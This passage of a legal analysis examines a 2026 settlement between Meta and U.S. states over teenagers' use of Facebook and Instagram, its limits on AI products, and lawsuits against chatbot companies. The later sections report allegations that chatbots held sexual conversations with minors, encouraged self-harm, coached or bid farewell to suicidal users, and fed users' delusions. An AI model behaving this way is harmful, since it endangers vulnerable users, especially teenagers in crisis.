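This makes the states' gains temporary. If the time limits lapse in 2032 and a state then passes its own two-hour limit, Meta can sue to stop it. Google and TikTok have waived no rights and can challenge any such law now.

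### Can a settlement require what a statute cannot?

Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who specializes in online speech, thinks the states went around the Constitution. *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) calls the agreement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressured a company into limiting speech that the government could not limit directly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association, which alleged that a New York regulator had threatened insurers and banks to make them cut ties with it. Kosseff argues that Meta's consent was hardly more voluntary than theirs, since Meta faced a claim it had estimated at up to $1.4 trillion.

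In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan argues the opposite, that because Meta agreed to the terms, the First Amendment objections to similar laws don't apply to the settlement. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent judgment can provide more than a court could have ordered after a trial. The New York case also differs from Meta's because the regulator there had allegedly used the threat of enforcement to punish a group for its views, whereas the states suing Meta had claims that a judge had found fit for trial. Defendants settle because they might lose, and if that made a settlement involuntary, no company could settle with a government.

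Kosseff's better argument is that Meta can give up its own right to decide what its feeds look like, but should not be able to give up its users' right to read and speak, since they did not sign the settlement. Users would have trouble raising this in court because they would first need to show that the settlement, rather than Meta's own preference, had deprived them of something specific.

The problem is more serious for the terms on content than for a term such as the block on filters that reshape a teenager's face, which doesn't restrict what anyone can read. Meta must limit teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", which includes material that many states could not ban for minors, such as posts about gambling or risky stunts. It must also interrupt repeated exposure to what the agreement calls sensitive aggregate content. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this means topics such as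 dieting or fitness, which are harmless in one post but may hurt a teenager who sees hundreds.

Meta already had most of these content rules, but now the states can enforce them. EFF warns that Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion pills, and has used its nudity rule against posts about breast cancer. An attorney general who wanted less of this material could accuse Meta of applying its rules too loosely. Meta could answer that the definitions refer to its own standards, but a company facing 51 possible enforcers may find it cheaper to remove a lawful post than to defend it.

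### Privacy for adults and for teenagers

The age checks affect every adult who uses Facebook or Instagram in the participating states. Kosseff objects that they threaten anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court has long protected. As soon as Meta has determined a user's age, it must queue the data from the check for deletion, then delete it within a "reasonable period" that the agreement doesn't define. It may keep some records about the checks for as long as it needs them to detect cheating. EFF points out that the attorneys general did not promise not to seek the data for other investigations.

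An adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager can appeal, and Meta must decide in a "timely manner". Many adults may never have to submit anything, because Meta can try to infer their age from data it already has. Inferring age spares them a face scan but relies on the tracking that privacy advocates want to reduce.

To loosen the limits, teenagers must link their account to a parent's, which lets the parent see how long they spend on the apps, whom they are connected to and who messages them. The parent also gets a notice when an adult first exchanges messages with the teenager, and when the teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Such a notice could save a life, but a list of contacts could reveal to hostile parents that their child is gay. EFF also doubts that Meta can reliably tell whether the supervising adult is a parent.

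Supervision will probably become a bigger concern as more families use it. Few have so far, but the time limits now give a teenager who wants a third hour on Instagram a reason to ask for supervision.

Legislation would not avoid most of these problems. Any law that treats teenagers differently requires a platform to find out which users are teenagers, and laws in several states give parents similar control. But a legislature could bar officials from using age-check data for other purposes, which the agreement does not do.

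### Who wrote the agreement, and who reviewed it

Lawyers and technical experts for Meta and the states negotiated the agreement in private. Teenagers, parents, rival companies and civil liberties groups had no draft to comment on. Legislators also bargain in private, but they normally have to publish a bill and vote on it, and opponents can propose amendments.

The court's review did little to make up for this. Courts mainly ask whether a consent judgment is lawful and whether both the negotiations and the terms were fair. According to the joint motion published by the Oregon Department of Justice, courts presume that a consent judgment is valid if experienced lawyers negotiated it at arm's length. The parties' argument on these points ran less than two pages and did not discuss users' speech or privacy. Both sides wanted approval, so neither had a reason to raise objections on those grounds.

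Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust case, federal law normally requires it to publish the terms and accept public comments for 60 days. A similar period would have delayed Meta's changes by two months, a short wait for rules that last up to ten years. Judges in other states may still examine the agreement more closely before entering their own consent judgments.

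Users cannot enforce the agreement, but they might not be able to enforce a statute either. The main child-safety bill in the House of Representatives would give enforcement power to the FTC and state attorneys general.

The ten-year term is easier to defend. Calvert calls the deal an experiment, and it makes sense for time limits to expire when there is so little evidence about them. But an experiment needs someone to measure the results, and these limits will end on a fixed date without anyone having to study whether they helped.

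### What settlements do better

Supporters of the agreement can point to how quickly it will take effect. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022, and the Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it never became law. Most of Meta's changes are due within six months of the settlement. But teenagers will have waited more than five years for them, counting from the states' investigation in 2021.

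The states also had information that legislators usually don't, because a party to a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They learned that hardly any teenagers had turned on the Take a Break reminder, which was a good reason to insist on limits that apply by default.

The settlement's negotiators could write very specific rules. Few legislators would have thought to exempt videos of 22 minutes or more, but not those padded to reach that length. A statute that detailed would go out of date, whereas the parties to a settlement can ask a court to change its terms. Democratic and Republican attorneys general signed the same text. A judge can enforce it without first hearing years of argument about whether it is constitutional.

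A court can also impose rules after a trial, as a judge did in New Mexico. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement did not go as far as what New Mexico had already won. But Meta is appealing the New Mexico order and has promised not to challenge the settlement, so the settlement's weaker terms may last longer.

### What Congress is considering

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combines several bills on children's safety and privacy, including a version of KOSA. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable" policies to address harms such as violence, sexual abuse and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). Many of its duties would apply if a company should have known that a user was a minor, so companies would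 gain less from not finding out whether users are minors than they do under COPPA.

The Senate's version of KOSA goes further. It would create a duty of care, requiring platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including anxiety and depression linked to compulsive use. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on August 5, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). In March, the Senate separately passed a children's privacy bill that would extend protections to those under 17.

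Unlike a list of banned features, a duty of care would cover features that nobody has invented yet. But it is also vaguer, so a platform might remove lawful posts about depression to be safe. Both bills could fail in court for the same reason as the state laws. The Senate bill exempts some news and sports sites, which a court could treat as a distinction based on content. The House bill defines platforms by their design but covers only those whose main purpose is sharing users' posts, and the Arkansas judge objected to a similar distinction.

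Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) describes resistance to an effort to pair the child-safety bills with a federal law that would override some state AI laws.

On November 4, 2026, ten weeks after the settlement, 45 attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (2026) lists the 45, 43 of whom had signed the Meta agreement. Torrez also signed the letter, but the attorneys general of Florida and Texas did not. The group called the settlement's safeguards significant but said they could not protect children consistently across the industry. It asked for minimum standards that would outlast the agreement, cover all social media and gaming platforms, and let states go further.

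The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agrees that Congress should act but dislikes both bills. Its *Meta’s Settlement Shows the Costs of Congress’ Failure to Set National Rules* (2026) argues that companies now face huge lawsuits over standards Congress never set, while families face different rules in each state. The attorneys general want a national minimum so that states can keep adding to it. A federal law on their terms would reduce the differences between states but not end them.

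### How Europe, Britain and Australia regulate platforms

The European Union, Britain and Australia chose statutes enforced by standing regulators.

| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | Australia's minimum age law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks and pay for yearly audits | Assess risks to children and reduce them; keep children away from pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts |
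| Regulator | European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for others | Ofcom | eSafety Commissioner |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide yearly revenue | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | A$49.5 million |
| Early enforcement | A €120 million fine for X in December 2025, on matters unrelated to children | Fines in 2025 mainly for pornography sites and small services, the largest £1 million | Platforms restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks |

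Six percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion, so the EU could fine Meta almost as much in one decision as the company will pay the American states over ten years. Britain's maximum fine would be about $20 billion. Australia's equals roughly an hour and a half of Meta's revenue, so a company that cared only about money might treat it as a minor expense.

None of the three laws sets a daily time limit. The European and British laws require companies to find the risks in their own services and deal with them, and regulators publish guidance on how. The EU's 2025 guidelines recommend private accounts for minors and turning off autoplay and notifications by default, much like parts of the Meta agreement. Companies can choose other measures if they work equally well.

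Unlike the Meta agreement, the EU law also sets no end date for its audits, lets approved researchers demand data from the largest platforms, and lets users seek compensation for losses that a violation causes.

Legislators in these places have more freedom than those in the US because their courts generally allow proportionate limits on speech. Their laws can still be challenged in court. In December 2025, Reddit sued in Australia's High Court, arguing that the age limit infringes the country's implied freedom of political communication.

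A standing regulator can also be slow. The European Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay broke the law. TikTok could then respond before any final decision.

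## Does the settlement cover AI products?

The settlement covers Facebook and Instagram, including AI-generated videos in their feeds, but it mostly leaves out Meta's chatbot and would leave out a separate Meta app for AI video. The states gave up few legal claims over those products, so they can still sue Meta if its chatbots harm children. Unlike a settlement, which applies only to the products it defines, a duty of care like the one in the Senate bill would apply to whatever a platform built next.

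### The two definitions

The agreement covers only Facebook and Instagram, each of which it calls a "Meta SMP", short for social media platform. It excludes Meta's other products, even those integrated with Facebook or Instagram. By that definition, Threads is outside the agreement, although people can sign in to it with an Instagram account.

A second term, "New SMP Entrant", deals with social media platforms that arrive later. It excludes products, services and features whose primary function is to provide AI features, chatbots or interactions with AI.

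The two definitions exclude AI products for different reasons. The first excludes Meta's chatbot because it is a separate product, whatever technology it uses. The second excludes a newcomer if AI is its main purpose. A part of Instagram can use AI and still be covered. Meta uses AI to choose posts for the feed and to estimate users' ages, and the agreement has rules for both. It also requires Meta to build an AI model that finds children under 13. The gap in coverage is AI that teenagers talk to or use to make things.

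### A chatbot inside Instagram, after the daily limit

Suppose a 15-year-old uses up the two-hour limit by 8 p.m. and then opens a chat with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, inside Instagram. The chat will almost certainly stay available. Meta AI has its own app and website, so Meta can easily describe it as a separate product integrated with Instagram. And even if the chatbot counts as part of Instagram, messaging stays available after the limit.

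A state could reply that the exception for messaging is meant for conversations with friends and family, not with software that Meta runs. That argument is reasonable, but to shut the chat off, the state would also have to show that the chatbot is part of Instagram. The same reasoning applies between midnight and 6 a.m., when teenagers can still send messages.

Meta probably could not advertise the chatbot when the two hours run out, because at that point it is not allowed to suggest opening messages or switching to another Meta app. An invitation to chat would break the rule on messages if the chatbot is part of Instagram's messaging, and would come very close to breaking the rule on switching apps if it is a separate product.

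Search is harder to classify. Since 2024, Meta has let people ask Meta AI questions through Instagram's search bar. The agreement requires Meta to notify a supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. If the teenager types those terms into the search bar and Meta AI answers, a state would argue that Instagram's search rules apply, while Meta could argue that the teenager was using Meta AI. The text supports both readings, so Meta might not have to notify the parent.

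Meta has some rules of its own for chatbots, including parental controls it announced in October 2025 (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). But if the agreement doesn't cover the chatbot, Meta could withdraw those controls without breaching it.

### AI-generated videos on Instagram

The agreement much more clearly covers a feed of AI-generated videos on Instagram. The daily limit applies to feeds, stories and short videos, regardless of whether a person or a machine made them. A teenager who watches two hours of AI-generated Reels has used up the day's allowance, and the overnight block applies as well.

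In September 2025 Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in the Meta AI app. If Meta added Vibes to Instagram as a separate tab under that name, it could argue that Vibes was another Meta product and therefore exempt from the limit. The states would answer that a feed inside Instagram is part of Instagram, and that otherwise Meta could escape the limit by renaming features.

The states' argument explains the limit better, but a judge might not decide the case on that basis. In *United States v. Armour* (1971), the Supreme Court held that courts must find the scope of a consent judgment in its text, not in what would serve one side's purposes. A judge would therefore start with the words about integrated products. Those words would probably favor the states if Vibes used the same accounts as Instagram and worked only inside it, while Meta would have a better case if teenagers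 could use the same feed in another app.

AI may also make it easier to exploit the exception for videos of at least 22 minutes. The exception excludes padded videos and compilations of shorter clips, which works reasonably well while long videos are expensive to make. But a 22-minute cartoon that an AI system generates from one prompt is not a compilation, and it is hard to say what would count as padding when the person asked for 22 minutes. If such videos become cheap and popular, teenagers could spend hours watching them outside the limit.

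### A new app for AI-generated video

If Meta launched a separate app for AI-generated video, the daily limit would not apply to it. The limit covers only Facebook and Instagram, so the new app would be exempt even if it and Instagram linked to each other. But Meta could not direct teenagers to the app when their time on Instagram ran out.

It is less clear whether such an app could count as a New SMP Entrant, because people could disagree about its primary function. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let users generate short videos, share them and scroll through other people's. Someone who thinks of such an app as a video generator would say AI is its primary function. But most people on video apps watch far more than they make, so for them the app does much the same thing as TikTok, and scrolling past an AI-generated video is not obviously an interaction with AI.

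A chatbot app is an easier case. Its primary function is interaction with AI, so the exclusion applies even if the app has a few social features, such as sharing a conversation with friends.

None of this would impose duties on OpenAI or any other company that did not sign. The definition could affect a competitor's app only indirectly, through the terms that link Meta's duties to those of the rest of the industry.

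The states could ask a court to extend the agreement to AI products later, but they would probably fail without Meta's consent. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed judges to modify a consent judgment when circumstances have changed significantly, but said that a party should not ordinarily get a change because of events it had anticipated. The negotiators wrote an exclusion for AI into the 2026 agreement, so the states would struggle to argue that they had not anticipated AI products.

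If Meta settled with Florida or New Mexico and accepted limits on its chatbots, the signatories could also try to claim the same limits under the clause that entitles them to matching terms. Meta would object that a deal about chatbots settles different claims, and it might be right.

### Which claims over AI the states gave up

The settlement releases Meta from claims over the conduct that the states alleged in their lawsuits, which were about feeds, filters, notifications, children's data and what Meta said about safety. That is narrower than Calvert's description of the agreement as resolving the signatories' "harms-to-minors claims", which sounds broad enough to include harm from chatbots. Meta introduced Meta AI in September 2023, four weeks before the states filed their joint complaint and after they had been investigating Instagram for about two years. A state that sued Meta because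 a chatbot had sexual conversations with a 14-year-old would be suing over different conduct.

The release probably ends one claim about AI, the disputed allegation that Meta trained AI models on data from suspected under-13s, which the states had made part of their COPPA claim. A state could try to revive it by arguing that the allegation came too late to be part of the lawsuit. But both sides had already argued about it in court, so Meta would have a strong answer.

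The states also gave up privacy claims over the data that Meta needs for its under-13 model. ComplexDiscovery calls this part of the release narrow and deliberate. It covers only Meta and the other parties defined in the agreement, so it would not protect a separate AI company that collected similar data to find its own underage users. The states could still sue Meta if it used the same data to train a chatbot.

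A deception claim could be harder to classify. The states accused Meta of a long campaign to convince parents that its services were safe. If a state now alleged that Meta's general assurances about safety had been false because of what its chatbots were doing, Meta would say that the states had already settled their claims over those assurances. The state would do better to rely on statements Meta made about the chatbots themselves.

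The release also excludes some investigations, which the agreement identifies only by citing a letter that Colorado's attorney general sent on August 25, 2026, the day before the settlement. It is unknown which investigations the letter names or whether any concerns AI. The Colorado Attorney General's announcement of the settlement mentions neither the letter nor AI.

If the letter names an investigation of Meta's chatbots, it would remove any doubt that the states can continue that investigation. If it doesn't, the states could still bring most claims over chatbots, because they never alleged the conduct behind those claims. The letter would matter most for borderline claims, such as the one about training AI on children's data.

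### Why the agreement sets no precedent for AI companies

The parties agreed that the settlement sets no precedent and no standard of care, and they restricted its use as evidence in other cases. These clauses limit how anyone suing an AI company can use the settlement.

The clause on precedent adds little to existing law, because Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement without deciding whether Meta had broken the law. Even if she had decided that, her ruling would not have bound a court hearing a case against a chatbot company.

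The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects from a reasonable company, and a company that falls below it is negligent. Without this clause, a parent suing a chatbot company could argue that Meta's agreement shows what a careful company does for teenagers at night. The clause gives the chatbot company a good answer, since even the parties said that the agreement sets no such standard.

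Courts also look at what companies in an industry actually do, and no clause in a settlement can prevent that. If Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all close their feeds to teenagers at midnight, a parent suing a chatbot company could point to how those apps work rather than to the settlement, and a jury may wonder why the chatbot stays open. The company would reply that its product is different, and the judge might agree that the comparison proves nothing.

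The restriction on evidence has a similar weakness, because even where it applies, it doesn't stop a witness from explaining that Instagram can block a 15-year-old's account overnight. A separate federal rule keeps out evidence that a defendant improved safety after an injury, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. The Ninth Circuit held in 1991 that this rule covers only the defendant's own improvements, so a chatbot company could not use it to keep out evidence of Meta's.

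### What the attorneys general said about AI

On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser of Colorado said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern". In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expected the settlement to lead to growing pressure from the states on chatbot developers.

Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee said "you're going to see the next domino fall very soon". Fox Business' *Meta’s $18B settlement could be first ‘domino’ for Big Tech* adds that he thought the agreement set a precedent for holding AI companies accountable as well as social media companies. That is the outlet's paraphrase, and the agreement did not set a precedent in the legal sense. In the remarks quoted, Skrmetti warned more generally that technology companies would face consequences if they designed products to exploit the vulnerabilities of children's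 brains.

Some other predictions from that week were not about AI. Speaking about social media platforms, Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, said that Meta was the first to agree to such reforms and "will not be the last", according to News From The States.

The attorneys general had been linking AI to social media's harms to children for at least a year. In August 2025, Raoul, Jackson and colleagues sent AI companies, including Meta, a letter about harm to children. They wrote that social media had hurt children partly because government watchdogs "did not do their job fast enough", and added "Lesson learned." They said AI's potential harms dwarf those of social media. Weiser, Skrmetti, Rob Bonta of California and William Tong of Connecticut also signed the letter.

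These statements matter because the same officials decide whom to sue next, and families and some states have already sued chatbot companies. The Meta case showed officials that a bipartisan coalition could hold together for five years, get a company's internal documents and reach trial. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay told Tech Policy Press that by asking the court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that its design "can be regulated by law enforcers". Legally, Meta made no such admission, and it kept its right to challenge statutes that impose the same rules. But AI companies will now find it harder to argue that no product could work under such limits, because Instagram operates under them.

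The settlement gives the states a financial incentive to reach deals with other social media companies but not with chatbot companies, because Meta's contingent payment depends on what its social media rivals do. Those rivals could also ask for Meta's definitions in their own agreements. Google could then accept limits on YouTube that did not affect Gemini, its chatbot. Snap would find it harder to exclude My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat, because My AI has no app of its own and looks much more like a feature than a separate product.

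## Can the same legal claims succeed against AI chatbot companies?

Families and at least 12 states have sued chatbot companies over harm to users, making claims much like those against Meta. Deception claims are the easiest to apply to chatbots because they depend on what a company said about its product. Design claims are less settled. A federal judge let some proceed in 2025, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on them, and no jury seems to have reached a verdict in a chatbot case by early December 2026.

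### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service, designed to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with its users through AI characters, many of which other users created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations there. His mother, Megan Garcia, blamed a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free speech group FIRE. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the service, along with its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop Character.AI.

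On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism explained that such a claim is hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died. She did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

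In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over several underage users, two of whom had killed themselves, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The companies did not disclose the terms. Garcia's case was due to go to trial in November 2026, so the settlement prevented what might have been the first jury verdict on a chatbot, and any appeal.

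### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 is a weaker defense for a chatbot company than it was for Meta, because the company's own system writes the replies instead of displaying other people's posts. Under the statute, anyone who helps create information counts as providing it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would fall outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said the same.

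Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. In July 2026, Google failed to get a defamation lawsuit dismissed over false statements its AI made about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

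Chatbot companies may still have some protection when a chatbot repeats a web page word for word, because the page's author provided the words. Character Technologies could also argue that a user who wrote the description of a seductive character was responsible for how it behaved. That argument might protect the company from liability for the description, but the company's model generated every reply.

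A family suing over a chatbot can therefore blame the harmful words themselves, which a family suing over posts on Instagram usually cannot do.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment is a bigger problem for plaintiffs. Character Technologies told Conway that courts had long dismissed lawsuits blaming speech for a suicide. One of its examples was a case over the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution", the Daily Journal reported. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech, because Garcia wanted a court order that would change the chatbots' responses.

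Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a large language model count as speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, so the First Amendment remained an issue in the case.

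One reason to doubt that a chatbot's output is protected speech is that nobody at the company chooses the words. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's decisions remain protected expression if the company leaves them to an AI system. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, welcomed Conway's opinion as thoughtful. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Conway was wrong because the characters communicate with people in words.

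The critics are probably right that a general rule denying free-speech protection to chatbot output would be dangerous. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* said a government could then order chatbots to recognize only two genders. She compared the lawsuits to California's violent video game law, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. But that law restricted sales to minors in advance, while a family suing over a death wants compensation for a particular injury.

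Even if a court treated a chatbot's output as speech, the First Amendment would not protect all of it. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defense. A chatbot's replies to a teenager in crisis are closer to Carter's messages, which she sent to one person she knew was suicidal, than to a song addressed to the public. A court would still have to decide what the company knew and intended.

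### Defective design

A plaintiff who claims strict product liability has to show that a defect in a product caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. It is uncertain whether software counts as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

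Conway drew a similar line, treating Character.AI as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Training a model to agree with its users is a design choice, but users encounter the result only through what the model writes.

K.G.M. won the Los Angeles case against Meta and Google on negligence, which does not require the app to be a product. Families suing chatbot companies can therefore make the same claim, though the verdict does not settle whether they would win. The California judge had thrown out the product liability claims in 2023, so *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) is wrong to describe the jury as finding that the platforms were defective products.

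California has two tests for defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025, relies on this test against OpenAI. Under the second test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

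The second test favors a general-purpose chatbot, since OpenAI can point to hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for homework, work or medical questions. But a jury would have to compare those benefits with the risks of the disputed feature, not of ChatGPT as a whole. The Raines say a safer design was available because OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

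California also lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases show the jury improvements a company made after the injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. The Raines could use those controls to argue that a safer design was feasible all along.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son to kill himself. OpenAI denied causing his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also said he had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, but a company generally has to plan for foreseeable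 misuse, and a teenager ignoring the terms of use is easy to foresee.

A person's suicide after using ChatGPT is, on its own, weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. In October 2025 OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users. At the worldwide rate of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Plaintiffs therefore need evidence that ChatGPT changed what a particular person did.

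Transcripts can supply some of that evidence. On the morning of his death, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell. A jury can judge that exchange without a study of average effects. A complete transcript may also help OpenAI, since it would include any earlier messages in which the chatbot urged the user to get help. Transcripts cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

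Courts also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that relieved others of liability. Exceptions apply, particularly when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or helped bring it about. The families' lawyers will argue that these exceptions cover a product that discusses a teenager's suicide plans with him for months.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Character Technologies faced at least 10 known lawsuits, involving six adults and four minors, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens. In February, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Of the eight cases lawyers described when they asked for the coordination, five were over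 deaths and only two involved minors, Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI has had less success delaying a related federal case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible.

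### Failure to warn

To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it did not adequately warn of it, and that an adequate warning could have prevented the injury. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI would now find it hard to deny knowing that suicidal people confide in ChatGPT, although that is different from knowing that the chatbot makes them worse.

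It is harder to prove that a warning would have helped. A general notice on the sign-up page might not have changed a lonely 16-year-old's behavior, but his parents might have acted on an alert about a specific conversation. The families' better argument is therefore that OpenAI should have alerted the parents. Publicity about these deaths may weaken later failure-to-warn claims, because a company has less duty to warn of a danger that everyone knows about.

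Some claims go further and seek to hold a chatbot company liable for harm a user did to someone else. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that OpenAI has also said ChatGPT gave him only facts available from public sources. This defense is much stronger for factual answers than for months of intimate conversation with a child.

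### From warning letters to state lawsuits

Attorneys general warned AI companies before suing them. In August 2025, 44 of them sent a letter to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies. They paid particular attention to Meta because Reuters had found an internal document that allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. They wrote that the companies have "a legal obligation" to children "as consumers", as quoted in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. In December, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed their delusions. They warned that the companies could face civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

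The companies answered mostly with voluntary changes. Meta said the examples in its document were mistakes and that it had removed them. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman in September 2025. In October Character Technologies announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, and in December OpenAI published rules for how its models should treat teenagers. Families were already suing Character Technologies and OpenAI, so both companies were under pressure from lawsuits as well as the letters.

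The changes did not prevent lawsuits from the states in 2026.

| Month | State | Defendant | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kentucky | Character Technologies and its founders | The service exposed minors to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm, while the company called it safe |
| May | Pennsylvania | Character Technologies | A chatbot posed as a doctor |
| June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | They hid known risks and marketed ChatGPT to children |
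| October | Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | ChatGPT wins users' trust, then reinforces delusions and encourages harm, while the company calls it safe |
| November | Oregon | OpenAI | Child safety failures |

All of these states except Florida also signed the Meta agreement. A separate group of 42 states, led by New York, is investigating OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article. British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

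Kentucky and Florida named individuals as defendants, which the 29 states did not do in their federal case against Meta. If the claims against Altman or Character.AI's founders succeed, both the companies and the people who approved their products could have to pay. Those two states would have to prove what each individual personally did.

### Deception

The October lawsuits rest mainly on consumer protection law, which was also the basis for New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta. As with Meta, neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment is much of an obstacle to a deception claim. The states also do not need to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

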